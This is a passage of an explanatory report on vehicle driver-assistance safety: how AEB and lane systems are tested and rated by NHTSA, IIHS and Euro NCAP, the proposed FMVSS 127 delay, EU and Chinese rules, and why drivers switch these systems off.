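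A car's chance of passing depends heavily on the number of runs in each test. Suppose a car avoids the dummy in 95% of runs, and NHTSA tests it in 20 situations. If one run per situation decides the result, the car has only a 36% chance of passing all 20. If it needs five successes out of seven in each situation, the chance is 93%. To have a 90% chance under the single-run rule, it would have to succeed in about 99.5% of runs. Carmakers therefore have to build in a large margin, probably by making cars brake earlier, which tends to produce more false activations.

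The 10 km/h allowance would have helped carmakers much less. In NHTSA's research on three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h, the moment AEB began to brake varied by at least 0.15 seconds. A car travelling at 40 km/h that would have stopped just short of the dummy hits it at about 20 km/h if it brakes 0.15 seconds later.

NHTSA replied that every standard requires carmakers to allow for differences between individual cars, and that the Alliance had not shown that AEB posed a special problem. It also pointed out that one 2023 model, which cost less than the average new car, had met the requirements even though its maker had not designed it to. The Alliance objected that even this model did not avoid the dummy in every run of the hardest test. One such car is good evidence that affordable parts can meet the standard, but weak evidence that every carmaker can do so reliably across its whole range.

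### How the ratings differ

Consumer ratings, unlike legal standards, can reward cars for exceeding the minimum. The main programs differ in how much they test and how they report results.

| Program | Emergency braking | Lane support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP, 2026 rules | Cars, motorcycles, cyclists and pedestrians, in varied conditions | Scored, including how smoothly it steers | Points toward a star rating |
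| IIHS | Car, motorcycle and semitrailer targets, with a separate pedestrian test by day and night | Only as a condition in the ratings of partial automation | A grade from poor to good |
| US New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) | Vehicles ahead; pedestrians from model year 2027 | Lane keeping assistance from model year 2027 | A list of recommended technologies |
| FMVSS 127 | Vehicles ahead and pedestrians | None | Pass or fail |

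IIHS made its braking test harder in 2024. The original test used speeds of 12 and 25 mph, while the new one includes an approach to a stationary car at 43 mph (70 km/h). According to figures that NHTSA cites, the share of vehicles that avoided the target in every run at that speed rose from 10% of 2023 models to 56% of 2024 models. Such a large rise in one year probably means that many carmakers could already improve their software but had little reason to until IIHS changed the test. Differences in which models IIHS tested each year may also have contributed.

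The American government's program has moved more slowly. NHTSA decided in late 2024 to add pedestrian AEB, lane keeping assistance, blind spot warning and blind spot intervention to NCAP, starting with 2026 models. NHTSA (2025) then postponed the change by a year. In May 2026 the agency proposed adding AEB that can avoid hitting pedestrians when the car is reversing, and later gave the industry another 30 days to comment.

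### Euro NCAP's attempt to prevent teaching to the test

Engineers who know the exact speed and position of every test target can tune a car to those few cases. Euro NCAP's Michiel van Ratingen told CarExpert that the organization needs "to step away from those single point optimisations" (*Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing*).

Euro NCAP's current rules, the *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), have applied since January 2026. The carmaker claims a level of performance, and the test laboratory checks that claim under non-standard conditions. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) lists changes in speed and starting position, roadside clutter, objects that block the view, and glare. A system that works only when the dummy is centered on an empty track should lose points.

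The lane tests are also now run at higher speeds. According to AVL, which sells testing equipment, the test car can now travel at up to 130 km/h and the other vehicle at up to 140 km/h. AVL also says that Euro NCAP links frontal-collision scores to driver monitoring, so that a car can respond differently when the driver is looking away. For example, the car can brake earlier, because a distracted driver is unlikely to be about to steer around the obstacle.

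Euro NCAP now also scores how smooth and intuitive lane support feels in everyday driving, after consumers complained of intrusive or unpredictable steering. Until recently, a carmaker could earn full marks for a system its customers strongly disliked. The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026* mentions constant warning noises as another common complaint.

Independent checkers test speed-limit assistance on public roads by comparing the limits the car displays with the real ones, according to ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026). This improves on track testing, though the results will still depend on the roads the checkers choose.

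### Two tests for false activations

FMVSS 127 has two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover road trenches, which can produce a strong radar echo. In the other, it drives between two parked vehicles. Testers run both tests with and without a robot pressing the brake, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the 2024 document that established the standard.

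These tests can catch a badly designed system, but they cannot show how often a car will brake by mistake on the road. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent tests, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 3/n. To show that it brakes falsely in fewer than one in 10,000 harmless situations, they would need about 30,000 runs without a mistake. Even at that rate, false activations can outnumber correct ones.

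Records from cars on the road are therefore a much better source. Regulators could require carmakers to report how often AEB activates and how often the driver cancels it by pressing the accelerator, although some of those cancellations would be drivers' mistakes. NHTSA considered data storage and documents on a carmaker's design process as alternatives to the two tests for its 2024 standard, but kept the tests.

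### Ratings of partial automation

In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards that are supposed to keep drivers attentive. It rated 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal and one acceptable (IIHS, *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). The acceptable system was Teammate on the Lexus LS, and the marginal ones were on the GMC Sierra and the Nissan Ariya.

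| Area | What IIHS requires | Systems that met every requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Notices a covered camera, a hidden face, a driver looking down, or hands that are off the wheel or busy | 0 of 14 |
| Attention reminders | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, and a third kind or a slowdown within 20 | 4 of 14 |
| Emergency procedures | Starts to slow within 35 seconds, calls for help and stays off for the rest of the drive | 1 of 14 |
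| Safety features | Works only with seat belts fastened and with AEB and lane keeping assistance on | 3 of 14 |

Systems did better on another group of IIHS requirements, which are meant to keep the driver involved. The driver must start or confirm every lane change. Lane centering must stay on when the driver steers within the lane, because a system that switches off at every small correction discourages people from steering at all. After a stop in traffic, adaptive cruise control may resume by itself only if the driver is watching the road and the stop has lasted no more than two minutes.

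General Motors' Super Cruise was the only system to meet all the requirements for emergencies, and it also met those for reminders and safety features. It still earned only a marginal rating, partly because it could change lanes without any input from the driver and switched off lane centering when the driver steered.

The time limits are generous. At 65 mph, a car travels 290 meters in the 10 seconds allowed for giving two kinds of alert, and about a kilometer in the 35 seconds allowed before it must begin slowing down. Seven systems still failed to give both kinds of alert within the first 15 seconds, and three took no emergency action when the driver ignored repeated warnings.

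Ford's systems came closest to passing the driver monitoring test and met every requirement for reminders, but IIHS rated them poor overall. In the test of hands-free systems, the driver holds a foam block about the size of a phone, and BlueCruise did not detect that the driver's hands were occupied. Nine days before IIHS published this result, a driver who was probably holding a phone crashed in Philadelphia with BlueCruise on. The rating therefore identified a weakness that mattered on the road. But the requirement for an alert within 10 seconds does not cover short glances like those before the San Antonio crash. Euro NCAP's rule handles these better because it adds them up.

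IIHS rated specific models with the software they had at the time, and its results for Tesla predate a recall in December 2023. It expected rapid improvement because at least one system did well in every category and some fixes needed only new software. The ratings measure safeguards, and nobody has yet shown that drivers with better-rated systems crash less.

Euro NCAP also rates partial automation separately from its main star rating. Its *Assisted Driving* protocol covers driver monitoring, the quality of the speed control and steering, and what the car does if the system fails or the driver becomes incapacitated. One test is a "cut-out", in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals another in front of it, as may have happened in the Philadelphia crash.

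The same car could rate well under one approach and poorly under the other. In Europe, a system that steers very well earns points for competence, but better steering can make a driver less attentive. IIHS avoids rewarding better steering by rating only the safeguards.

### Do track results predict real crashes?

AEB prevented a smaller-than-average share of rear-end crashes in models that failed NHTSA's 45 mph braking test. PARTS found the same for models that failed another set of government tests, in which the driver brakes and the car has to add braking force. Both comparisons covered 2018–2023 models.

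This is useful evidence that the tests measure something real, but it does not show that a higher score means a safer car. PARTS separated models that avoided contact in the 45 mph test from those that passed despite hitting the target, but its discussion highlights only the models that failed. A buyer can reasonably avoid a car that failed, but has less basis for choosing between two that passed.

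PARTS also classified models roughly. It counted a model as failing if any version of it failed, so some cars in that group may have had good systems. It counted a model as avoiding contact even if it hit the target in one or two runs. These misclassifications would tend to make the difference between good and bad systems look smaller than it is.

Oddly, models with no test results did better than average. PARTS urges caution about this group, since results may be missing only because a carmaker supplied an early version of the data or because the same model had different names in two databases. Cars that failed the tests can also differ from the average for reasons unrelated to testing. For example, they may have included more heavy pickups, in which AEB is less effective.

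A good result under one set of conditions may also be a poor guide to performance under others, as the Honda CR-V's trouble with reflective strips shows. NHTSA distinguishes the "idealized" conditions on its track from the variation on real roads, and it accounts for that variation when it estimates how many lives a standard will save.

Researchers could learn much more by comparing each model's real crash rate with its test scores, especially those from the newer, harder tests. PARTS has most of the data needed to do this, but it does not publish results by brand.

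### The voluntary pledge and its modest pass mark

In 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the American market promised IIHS and NHTSA that they would fit AEB to at least 95% of their vehicles with a gross weight rating of up to 8,500 pounds by 2023, and 95% of those up to 10,000 pounds by 2026. On December 2, 2026, IIHS announced that Stellantis, the owner of Ram and Jeep, had become the last of them to meet the final goal. It had put AEB on all of its heavier vehicles built in the year to August 31.

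The pledge required only modest performance from AEB. In tests at 12 and 25 mph, the system had to slow the car by 10 mph in one test or by 5 mph in both. Half a second of hard braking can slow a car from 25 to 15 mph, which removes 64% of its kinetic energy and can prevent injuries in the car ahead. But few people die in crashes at such speeds. According to NHTSA, of the fatal rear-end crashes in 2019 in which a car or light truck struck another vehicle, only 1% happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, while 38% happened where the limit was 65 mph or more. The pledge also did not require cars to brake for pedestrians.

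Still, the pledge put AEB on nearly all new cars years before the law will require it. About 90% of new light vehicles built in 2022 had it. Many of these systems also perform far better than the pledge required, partly because of the ratings.

NHTSA argues that voluntary measures leave gaps. Based on projected sales, only about 65% of new model-year 2022 vehicles met its NCAP braking tests. Electronic stability control and rearview cameras had reached only about 70% of vehicles while they were part of NCAP but not yet compulsory. The agency also doubts that ratings would spread pedestrian AEB as quickly, because that system protects someone other than the buyer.

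### What FMVSS 127 requires

In 2021, Congress ordered NHTSA to require AEB, and the agency issued FMVSS 127 in May 2024. The standard covers all new cars, SUVs, vans and pickups weighing up to 10,000 pounds fully loaded. The system must operate across one range of speeds and prevent a crash in tests across a lower range.

| | Vehicles ahead | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| AEB must operate | From 6 to 90 mph | From 6 to 45 mph |
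| Tests for avoiding contact | Up to 62 mph | By day and in the dark |

News reports often give the 90 mph figure without explaining that a car must start braking at that speed but does not have to stop in time. This compromise is sensible because late braking from such speeds can still save lives, while a requirement to stop would force cars to react to vehicles 90 meters away or more.

The tests in the dark are probably the most valuable part of the standard, because so many pedestrians die at night. The speed range is weaker, because the standard does not require a system to respond to pedestrians when the car is traveling faster than about 45 mph. In 2019, 47% of the pedestrians killed by the front of a car or light truck died on roads with a speed limit of 45 mph or more.

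Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, but the agency refused, except for police vehicles. AEB may still turn off as a side effect of another setting, such as a towing mode, if the carmaker has decided that it cannot brake safely with a trailer. The ban keeps more drivers protected, but it also makes false activations more serious, because an owner whose car often brakes for no reason has no easy way to stop it.

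The car must also warn the driver when AEB is not working properly, for instance because dirt covers a sensor. Tire shops are unsure how this requirement affects them, because a larger tire or a change in ride height can affect how AEB performs, and American law forbids repair businesses from disabling safety equipment. The Tire Industry Association wants NHTSA to explain when a modification would break that law, according to *TIA Seeks AEB Answers on Custom Tire Fitments* (Welch, 2026).

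### The predicted lives saved and the cost

NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million in 2020 prices. That includes $282 million for better software in every new vehicle and $72 million for radar on the 5% of vehicles that would need a second sensor. If Americans buy about 16 million new vehicles a year, the software costs about $18 per vehicle, and the radar adds about $90 to those that need it.

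NHTSA estimates the benefits at $6.2 billion to $7.6 billion, depending on how heavily it discounts future years. The cost per life saved, with injuries converted into an equivalent number of lives, is $550,000 to $680,000. The Department of Transportation considers a measure worthwhile at up to $11.6 million per life.

Carmakers complained that NHTSA had not fully considered the costs. They may be right, since $18 is very little for software that has to work almost every time. But the costs would have to be about 17 times higher to exceed even the lower estimate of the benefits. The stronger objection, which NHTSA now largely accepts, is that carmakers may not be able to meet the standard on time without causing more false braking.

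### The proposal to wait until 2031

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers to meet its automatic emergency braking (AEB) rule from September 1, 2029, to September 1, 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032 instead of September 2030. The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may differ from the target speed, and add a procedure for checking that a car can detect faults in its own AEB.

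The delay is only a proposal, and the 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA adopts the change. The public can comment for 60 days after the proposal appears in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. A court challenge to the standard is on hold, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, by the law firm Nelson Mullins. The government had told the court in March 2026 that it was preparing the delay.

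NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected." The agency cited its preliminary tests, in which 2025 models had trouble at high speed and in low light. It also asked for data on false braking, so it may be considering changes to the requirements themselves.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety groups, consumer groups and insurers, opposes the delay to the automatic emergency braking (AEB) rule. In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, its president, Chase (2026), calls the delay unnecessary because the industry already had more than five years to prepare and 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. She also finds it baffling that the government is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which themselves depend on automatic braking.

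The 90% figure counts every car with AEB, including those that meet only the pledge's low standard, so it does not show that the systems can pass much harder tests, which is what NHTSA doubts. The comparison with driverless cars is not decisive either, because a robotaxi company can afford far more expensive sensors than the maker of a cheap family car.

Chase's objection to the length of the delay is more persuasive. Two years ago, NHTSA used IIHS's figures to argue that the industry was improving quickly enough to be ready by 2029. Those figures came from a test at 43 mph, so slower progress at 62 mph and in the dark would not contradict them. But the announcement gives no failure rates for the 2025 models, so it is hard to judge how close they are to passing.

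Two more years without the standard could lead to roughly 700 additional deaths, based on NHTSA's estimate that it would save 362 lives a year. The number would be lower if many carmakers improved their systems anyway, as NHTSA expected them to do when redesigning their models.

NHTSA could reduce this cost by delaying only the hardest tests. Its 2023 proposal gave carmakers an extra year for some of the pedestrian tests in darkness, but in 2024 it replaced this with a single five-year deadline for all requirements. If the difficulties are limited to high speeds and low light, there is a good case for delaying only those tests and keeping the 2029 deadline for the rest.

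### The European Union's staged requirements

The European Union made driver assistance compulsory earlier than the United States and requires more systems. Its General Safety Regulation, passed in 2019, applies each requirement first to designs that carmakers submit for approval for the first time, and two years later to every new car sold. This gives carmakers time to finish production of older designs.

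| Systems required on cars | New types | All new cars |
|---|---|---|
| AEB for vehicles, emergency lane keeping, speed-limit assistance, drowsiness warning | July 2022 | July 2024 |
| AEB for pedestrians and cyclists, distraction warning | July 2024 | July 2026 |

Both stages are now complete. The distraction warning tracks the driver's gaze and, at speeds above 50 km/h, must alert a driver who has looked away for more than 3.5 seconds. At 120 km/h, the car covers 117 meters in that time. The limit is stricter than the five seconds the first version of BlueCruise allowed, but this warning, too, can miss a series of short glances.

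The European braking standard is easier to meet than FMVSS 127. It tests cars at up to 60 km/h, and near the top of that range it allows a car to hit the target at a reduced speed. Drivers may also switch AEB off, though it must come back on the next time they start the car. Europe chose to require many systems early at a moderate standard rather than, like the United States, one system later at a demanding standard. The law has guaranteed European buyers some protection since 2024, but meeting the standard is little evidence of how well a car brakes at highway speeds. Euro NCAP's voluntary ratings provide some of that information.

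### International and Chinese rules on partial automation

The General Safety Regulation requires emergency systems and warnings. Partial automation is optional, and separate rules determine what it may do. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers what it calls driver control assistance systems. Countries that apply it recognize one another's approvals, so a carmaker that gets a system approved in one can sell it in the others. The United States does not take part, and carmakers there certify their own vehicles without advance approval.

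The regulation requires a system to check that the driver is engaged, to give increasingly strong warnings if not, and to make clear that the driver remains responsible. It also forbids carmakers from misleading customers about what a system can do. American federal safety standards contain no comparable requirements for partial automation, which is why the NTSB wants NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring.

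Regulators planned to extend Regulation 171 in stages, starting with hands-on systems before more ambitious functions. Tesla therefore sought European approval for parts of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law. This article lets a national authority approve new technology that existing rules do not cover, if the carmaker can show that the technology is at least as safe. The authority then has to judge crash data like those Tesla submitted, which is much harder than checking whether a car passes a track test.

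China has focused on advertising and driver supervision. In March 2025, three people died in a Xiaomi SU7 that had been using partial automation shortly before it crashed. The following month the industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise such systems as autonomous driving and to test software updates properly before sending them to customers' cars.

In September 2025 the ministry published a draft of a compulsory national standard for "combined driver assistance", its name for partial automation. The draft covers systems that keep to one lane, those that can change lanes, and those that follow a navigation route. Carmakers would have to prove that each system drives competently, through tests on tracks and public roads, and that it notices when the driver stops supervising. FMVSS 127 covers neither requirement. The ministry proposed applying the standard to new models from January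 2027.

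## Which systems drivers switch off, and why

Most American drivers leave automatic emergency braking (AEB) on, but many switch off lane systems, and few use audible speed warnings. Surveys suggest far more disabling than inspections of parked cars do, partly because many surveys count drivers who switch a system off on only one trip in ten, while an inspector would usually find their systems on.

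### What inspectors found at dealerships

Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, had observers check the settings of 2,384 cars from the 2017 to 2023 model years that customers brought in for servicing at ten dealerships around Washington, DC. Because the observers checked the settings directly, the results do not depend on what drivers remember or are willing to admit.

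Nearly all of these cars had lane keeping assistance as well as lane departure warning. Lane keeping assistance was on in 76% of them, only the warning was on in 11%, and both were off in 13%. These percentages varied widely between brands.

| Brand | Cars | Steering on | Warning only | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazda | 706 | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Volvo | 724 | 89% | 4% | 7% |
| Hyundai | 192 | 58% | 7% | 34% |
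| Honda | 374 | 56% | 19% | 25% |
| Kia | 41 | 46% | 10% | 44% |
| Ford | 325 | 35% | 42% | 22% |

The 76% figure is probably too high for American drivers in general, because Mazdas and Volvos made up 60% of the sample. Across the other four brands, only 49% of cars had steering assistance switched on.

Use of lane systems has still risen. In a similar inspection in 2016, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2018, *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies*) found a lane system switched on in only 51% of 983 vehicles. Some of the increase to 87% (steering or warning) comes from the different mix of brands, but use also rose within each of three brands, Ford, Honda and Volvo.

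Honda has the longest record of how many drivers leave lane systems on. Only a third of 184 Hondas in an early inspection had lane departure warning on, according to The Day's *Drivers often turn off lane departure systems out of irritation* (2017). Wiacek, Firey and Mynatt, in *EDR Reported Driver Usage of Crash Avoidance Systems for Honda Vehicles*, read the crash recorders of 150 Hondas that crashed between 2017 and 2021 and found a lane system on in 49%. By 2023, 75% of Hondas checked at dealerships had one on. The three groups of Hondas differ in age and equipment, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

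Emergency braking was on in 149 of the 150 crashed Hondas. Cox and colleagues found it on in 93% of the 293 cars whose owners could turn it off permanently. The Ford F-150 was the main exception, with the system off in 14% of trucks. Ford lets owners turn it off permanently because they may mount equipment such as a snowplow on the front bumper. Many newer cars either do not let the driver disable emergency braking or turn it back on at the next start, so the share of all cars with it on is probably above 93%.

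Visual speed warnings, such as a speed limit icon that flashes or turns red, were on in 70% of the 1,214 cars that had them. Of the cars that could also make a sound, only 14% had the sound on. But drivers had not necessarily switched it off themselves. According to its manual, the 2017 Mazda CX-5 left the factory with its speed warning off, and 98% of the Mazdas in the study had the sound off, perhaps because many owners had never opened the menu. Among the 19 Hyundais and Kias with the same option, 16 had it on.

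The inspections have other limits. The Washington area is richer and more urban than most of the country, and each inspection captures only one moment. Cox and colleagues also studied only systems that keep their last setting, so their results don't cover systems that turn themselves back on.

### Why surveys give such different answers

*Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend*, by the British consumer organization Which?, reports that 54% of car owners turn off at least one of five systems at least some of the time. The British road safety charity Brake had found 41% in 2023. In Australia, a Monash University survey found that 20% of drivers had turned off safety features, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Safety Switch*. The insurer AAMI (2025) found 18%, but a survey for another Australian insurer, IAG, found 60%, according to Mulach's *Driver assistance tech can save lives*.

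| Survey | Who answered | What counted as disabling | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAG, Australia | About 2,000 drivers of cars with the systems | Turning off at least one | 60% |
| Which?, UK | 1,561 car owners | Turning off at least one of five, at least some of the time | 54% |
| Brake, UK | 2,033 car drivers | Having turned off safety features | 41% |
| Monash, Australia | More than 500 drivers | Having turned off safety features | 20% |
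| AAMI, Australia | 2,007 car drivers | Having ever "dialled down or turned off" any safety feature | 18% |

The wording of the survey question matters a great deal. Suppose every driver in a town switches off lane keeping assistance on one trip in ten, to get through roadworks. In a survey like the one by Which?, all of them would count as disabling a system. An inspector would find it on in 90% of their cars, which is much closer to the protection they have.

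The surveys also differ in that AAMI surveyed car drivers in general, including people whose cars are too old to have anything to turn off, while IAG surveyed only people with the systems. If 30% of Australian drivers had a car with the systems and 60% of those turned something off, that would be 18% of all drivers, and both surveys would be right. The 30% is an assumption, but the example shows that the gap need not reflect any difference in behavior.

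National rules may explain some of the difference between Britain and Australia. EU law requires speed-limit assistance, drowsiness warning, AEB and emergency lane keeping to be on every time the car starts. Which? says most British cars use software that also has to work in the EU, so a British driver who dislikes the speed warning has to turn it off on every trip. Australia has required AEB on all new cars since March 2025 but will not fully require lane keeping assistance until March 2029.

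This explanation is incomplete. Haghani and colleagues write that lane keeping assistance in most modern cars turns itself back on at the next start, partly because carmakers want good Euro NCAP ratings. Many Australian drivers therefore have the same experience as British drivers. Results from the Australian surveys also range from 18% to 60%, although the same rules applied in all of them. What each survey asked and whom it sampled probably matter more than the law.

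In the AAMI survey, 45% of the drivers who had turned something off named lane systems and 16% named AEB. That is about 8% and 3% of all the drivers surveyed. Smy, in *Australian drivers are turning off “annoying” safety systems, study shows*, compares the 16% with a British figure of 34% from Which? as if both covered drivers in general.

The British figure is hard to reconcile with the inspections. In the Which? survey, 46% of users sometimes turned off speed-limit assistance, 42% lane keeping assistance, 34% emergency braking, 32% drowsiness monitoring and 30% blind spot monitoring. According to Carscoops, a 2026 British survey found that 21.3% disable emergency braking. Some respondents may have been thinking of the collision warning or another system that brakes. Among more than 500 German truck drivers, 56% turned off lane keeping assistance but only 5% emergency braking, according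 to ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026), which is much closer to what inspectors saw in American cars.

### What drivers object to

In the AAMI survey, annoyance was a more common reason than distrust. Of those who had turned a feature down or off, 69% said it was annoying, distracting or too sensitive, 23% said they did not need it, and 13% said they did not trust it. In the Monash survey, nearly half of those who had disabled a system said it made them anxious or distracted, and 41% did not trust it to work properly.

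Lane warnings annoy people more than collision warnings because they come far more often. Many drivers change lanes without signaling, and the car treats each change as a drift. A driver who does this ten times a week and really drifts once a month gets more than 40 unwanted warnings for every useful one. Better sensors would not help, because the system is already working as designed. In the 2016 inspection, owners who had their lane systems off were more likely to call the warnings distracting and unnecessary.

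Sound makes unnecessary warnings more irritating, because a beep suggests that something urgent is happening. In the IAG research, distraction by alerts was the biggest barrier to using the systems, according to Insurance News. The distraction affects safety as well as comfort, since a driver who looks down to find out why the car is beeping is not watching the road.

Drivers object to unwanted steering because they feel they are losing control. Half of those in the Which? survey who turned off lane keeping assistance called it dangerous, annoying or distracting. On a narrow street, a driver often has to cross the center line to pass parked cars or give a cyclist room, and a car that steers itself back moves toward the parked cars or the cyclist. IAG's researchers watched 50 people drive with six systems, and lane keeping assistance drew the most complaints.

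Drivers lose confidence in speed warnings when the car misreads the limit. Carwow's *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don’t trust them* reports that Thatcham Research, which tests cars for British insurers, found cars displaying limits of 5 mph and 100 mph, neither of which exists in the UK. Carmakers could prevent these particular errors by making the software reject any number that is not a legal limit. But most people who told Which? they had turned off speed-limit assistance said they felt they did not need it, so more accurate readings may not change their minds.

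Which? and Haghani and colleagues both say that a single bad event can make a driver give up on a system. Neither shows how often this happens, and the surveys did not follow drivers before and after a false activation. The claim is plausible, though, because a false activation may be the only time in years that the owner notices the system. Repeated faults also wear down trust. One woman told Which? that her Hyundai i20 constantly misread speed limits, for example showing 80 mph in a 30 mph zone, and steered against her as she went around parked cars. She found the steering terrifying and thought about buying an older car without the technology.

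Some of the distrust comes from poor explanation. Haghani and colleagues note that many people learn to use the systems by trial and error, that manuals are hard to read, and that car sales staff often have little training in the systems. A driver who does not know that lane keeping assistance needs visible markings may think it is faulty when it does not work on a country road without them. In the IAG survey, 72% said they could benefit from more information. But the research report, as quoted by Insurance News, says that "Australian drivers are not simply uninformed". Many have used the systems and dislike what the car does, which a better manual will not change.

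### What makes a steering correction acceptable

Deylen and colleagues tried to find out why drivers tolerate some steering corrections and hate others. Drivers had complained to ANCAP that their cars put them in danger, took over the steering or reacted too strongly. The researchers compared test-track measurements from three models with known complaints, the MG4, BYD Atto 3 and Chery Omoda 5, with those from a Lexus NX, which served as a good example. In the tests, the cars drifted toward a line or road edge at 0.2 to 0.6 meters per second.

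The cars that drew complaints typically turned the steering wheel farther and faster, but neither distance nor speed alone reliably predicted complaints. A small, quick movement feels like a vibration, which some carmakers use deliberately as a warning. A large, slow movement feels gradual and leaves the driver with a sense of control. Drivers seem to object when the wheel moves both far and fast, which they describe as the car wrenching it out of their hands.

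Sideways acceleration predicted drivers' reactions less well, because people expect more of it in a sports car than in a van. Drivers also disliked the jolt of one-sided braking, steering that was hard to override, and corrections that sent the car toward the opposite line.

Drivers also complained about winding roads, but the study was less successful there. Testers drove each car through an S-bend at 100 km/h at least ten times, but could not separate the system's steering from the driver's. It remains unclear what a car should do differently on a narrow country road.

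Another weakness is that the researchers identified unpopular cars from complaints by drivers and the media and did not survey the owners of all 28 vehicles. A car that sells well will produce more complaints than a rare one with the same steering. The measurements are a sensible guide for engineers, but they do not show how many owners would leave a better-tuned system on.

*Early, Gentle Input May Make Lane Departure Prevention More Accepted* summarizes American research that tested cars from Ford, General Motors, Honda and Volvo. Owners more often left lane departure prevention on in the brands whose cars steered earlier and prevented more of the drifts. With only four brands, something else about the cars or their owners could explain the pattern.

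There is a good physical reason to steer early, though. To stop a sideways drift at speed v within a distance d, a car needs a constant sideways acceleration of:

Sideways acceleration = v² ÷ 2d

A car drifting sideways at 0.5 meters per second must decelerate sideways at 0.25 m/s² to stop the drift within 50 centimeters. If it waits until it has only 10 centimeters left, it needs 1.25 m/s², five times as much. Acting early allows a gentler correction, but the car will also correct many drifts that the driver was about to correct anyway.

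Smy reports that Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, told Which? that a car that intervenes sooner is easier to insure but more annoying to drive. For lane keeping, a gentle enough nudge may avoid most of the annoyance. Emergency braking is harder to make unobtrusive, because a driver will notice even light braking on an open road.

### Vibration, menus and higher thresholds

Replacing sound with vibration is probably the best-supported way to get drivers to leave lane warnings on. In a large field test that Cox and colleagues describe, drivers who could choose preferred a vibrating seat to a beep by nine to one. Lane departure warning was on twice as much in the vehicle that offered this choice as in one that could only beep. In the 2016 inspection, vibrating lane warnings were 16% more likely to be on than audible ones. In 2023, the two brands that still relied on sound, Hyundai and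 Kia, had the highest share of cars with everything off.

Drivers also seem to prefer lane systems that correct a drift to those that only warn about it. At least one lane system was switched on in 87% of cars with lane keeping assistance, compared with 59% of those with only a warning. The second group had just 22 cars, so the 59% is very uncertain, but the 2016 inspection included many more warning-only cars and also suggested this preference.

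Drivers may also be more likely to leave a system on if it is slightly harder to switch off. Lane systems controlled through a settings menu were on in 93% of cars, compared with 81% for those controlled by a button. After adjusting for brand and other differences, Cox and colleagues found that menu-controlled systems were 15% more likely to be on.

The Mazdas are a useful check because some had a menu for switching off the steering assistance and others had a button. The assistance was on in 96% of the cars with a menu and 98% of those with a button. There is no sign that the menu increased use, although use was already so high that it could hardly have risen. The Mazdas with a menu also had a button that suspends several systems until the next start, and the inspections could not show how often drivers pressed it.

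Drivers are more willing to accept speed warnings that sound only when they are well over the limit. In a survey that Cox and colleagues cite, 80% of drivers said they would accept a sound at 10 mph over the limit, but only 30% would accept one at 1 to 2 mph over. But a fixed allowance of 10 mph is a poor compromise on residential streets, because it lets a driver reach 35 mph in a 25 mph zone before any warning sounds, and a pedestrian hit at 35 mph is far more likely to die than one hit at 25 mph.

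A percentage threshold would work better. A warning at 11% over the limit would sound at about 28 mph in a 25 mph zone and 78 mph in a 70 mph zone. Carmakers could also start with a flashing icon and add a sound only if the driver does not slow down, as EU rules allow. Drivers who were about to slow down anyway would then not hear the sound.

Carmakers can change much of how these systems behave after they sell a car. Smy reports that Leapmotor recalibrated the systems in its C10 SUV after customers and journalists called them too sensitive, and that Mitsubishi made the driver monitoring in its Triton pickup less sensitive in 2024.

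### Systems that switch themselves back on

IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) suggests that carmakers could have speed warnings turn on every time the car starts, as the EU requires. A driver who turned a warning off one day would then not have to remember to turn it back on.

The objection is that drivers who have made a considered choice to switch systems off must repeat the same steps on every trip, and may come to resent the whole set of systems. When Which? asked Hyundai about the woman with the i20, the company replied that drivers can deactivate the systems each time they start the car, which is little help to someone who finds the steering frightening.

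There is little direct evidence on whether resets backfire. The high disabling figures in Britain might be a sign of resentment, but they are also what one would expect if people with resetting systems turn them off now and then. What matters for safety is how often the systems are on:

Use rate = 1 − (share of drivers who object × share of trips on which they switch the system off)

Suppose 40% of drivers object to lane keeping assistance. If the car remembers each driver's choice, the use rate is 60%. If the system turns back on for every trip and objectors switch it off on half of their trips, the use rate is 80%. Resentment of the reset would have to more than double the number of objectors to push the use rate below 60%. But if objectors switch the system off on nine trips out of ten, the reset raises the use rate only to 64%, and an increase in objectors from 40% to 45% would bring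 it back below 60%.

The effect of a reset therefore depends on how persistently drivers switch systems off, and survey results differ on this. Among the German truck drivers, 59% did not use their systems all the time, but only about one in five switched them off frequently. In the IAG survey, almost half of drivers turned systems off regularly. Carmakers could settle the question by using data from connected cars to compare the same model with and without a reset.

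If one button suspends several systems, a driver who presses it every morning to silence the speed warning may also switch off lane keeping assistance. Separate switches would avoid this.

The case for a reset is strongest for automatic emergency braking (AEB). Few drivers want it off, so few would have to turn it off again after each reset. Without a reset, someone who turned it off after one frightening false activation might leave it off for years.

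## How public trust affects the decision to buy

American drivers trust partial automation more than they did in 2019, but they trust self-driving cars less. Neither change has much effect on who gets automatic emergency braking (AEB), because nearly all new cars now come with it. Trust matters more for systems that buyers choose and pay for, such as partial automation. Trust in these systems can also do harm, since an advertisement that persuades someone to buy one may also persuade them not to supervise it.

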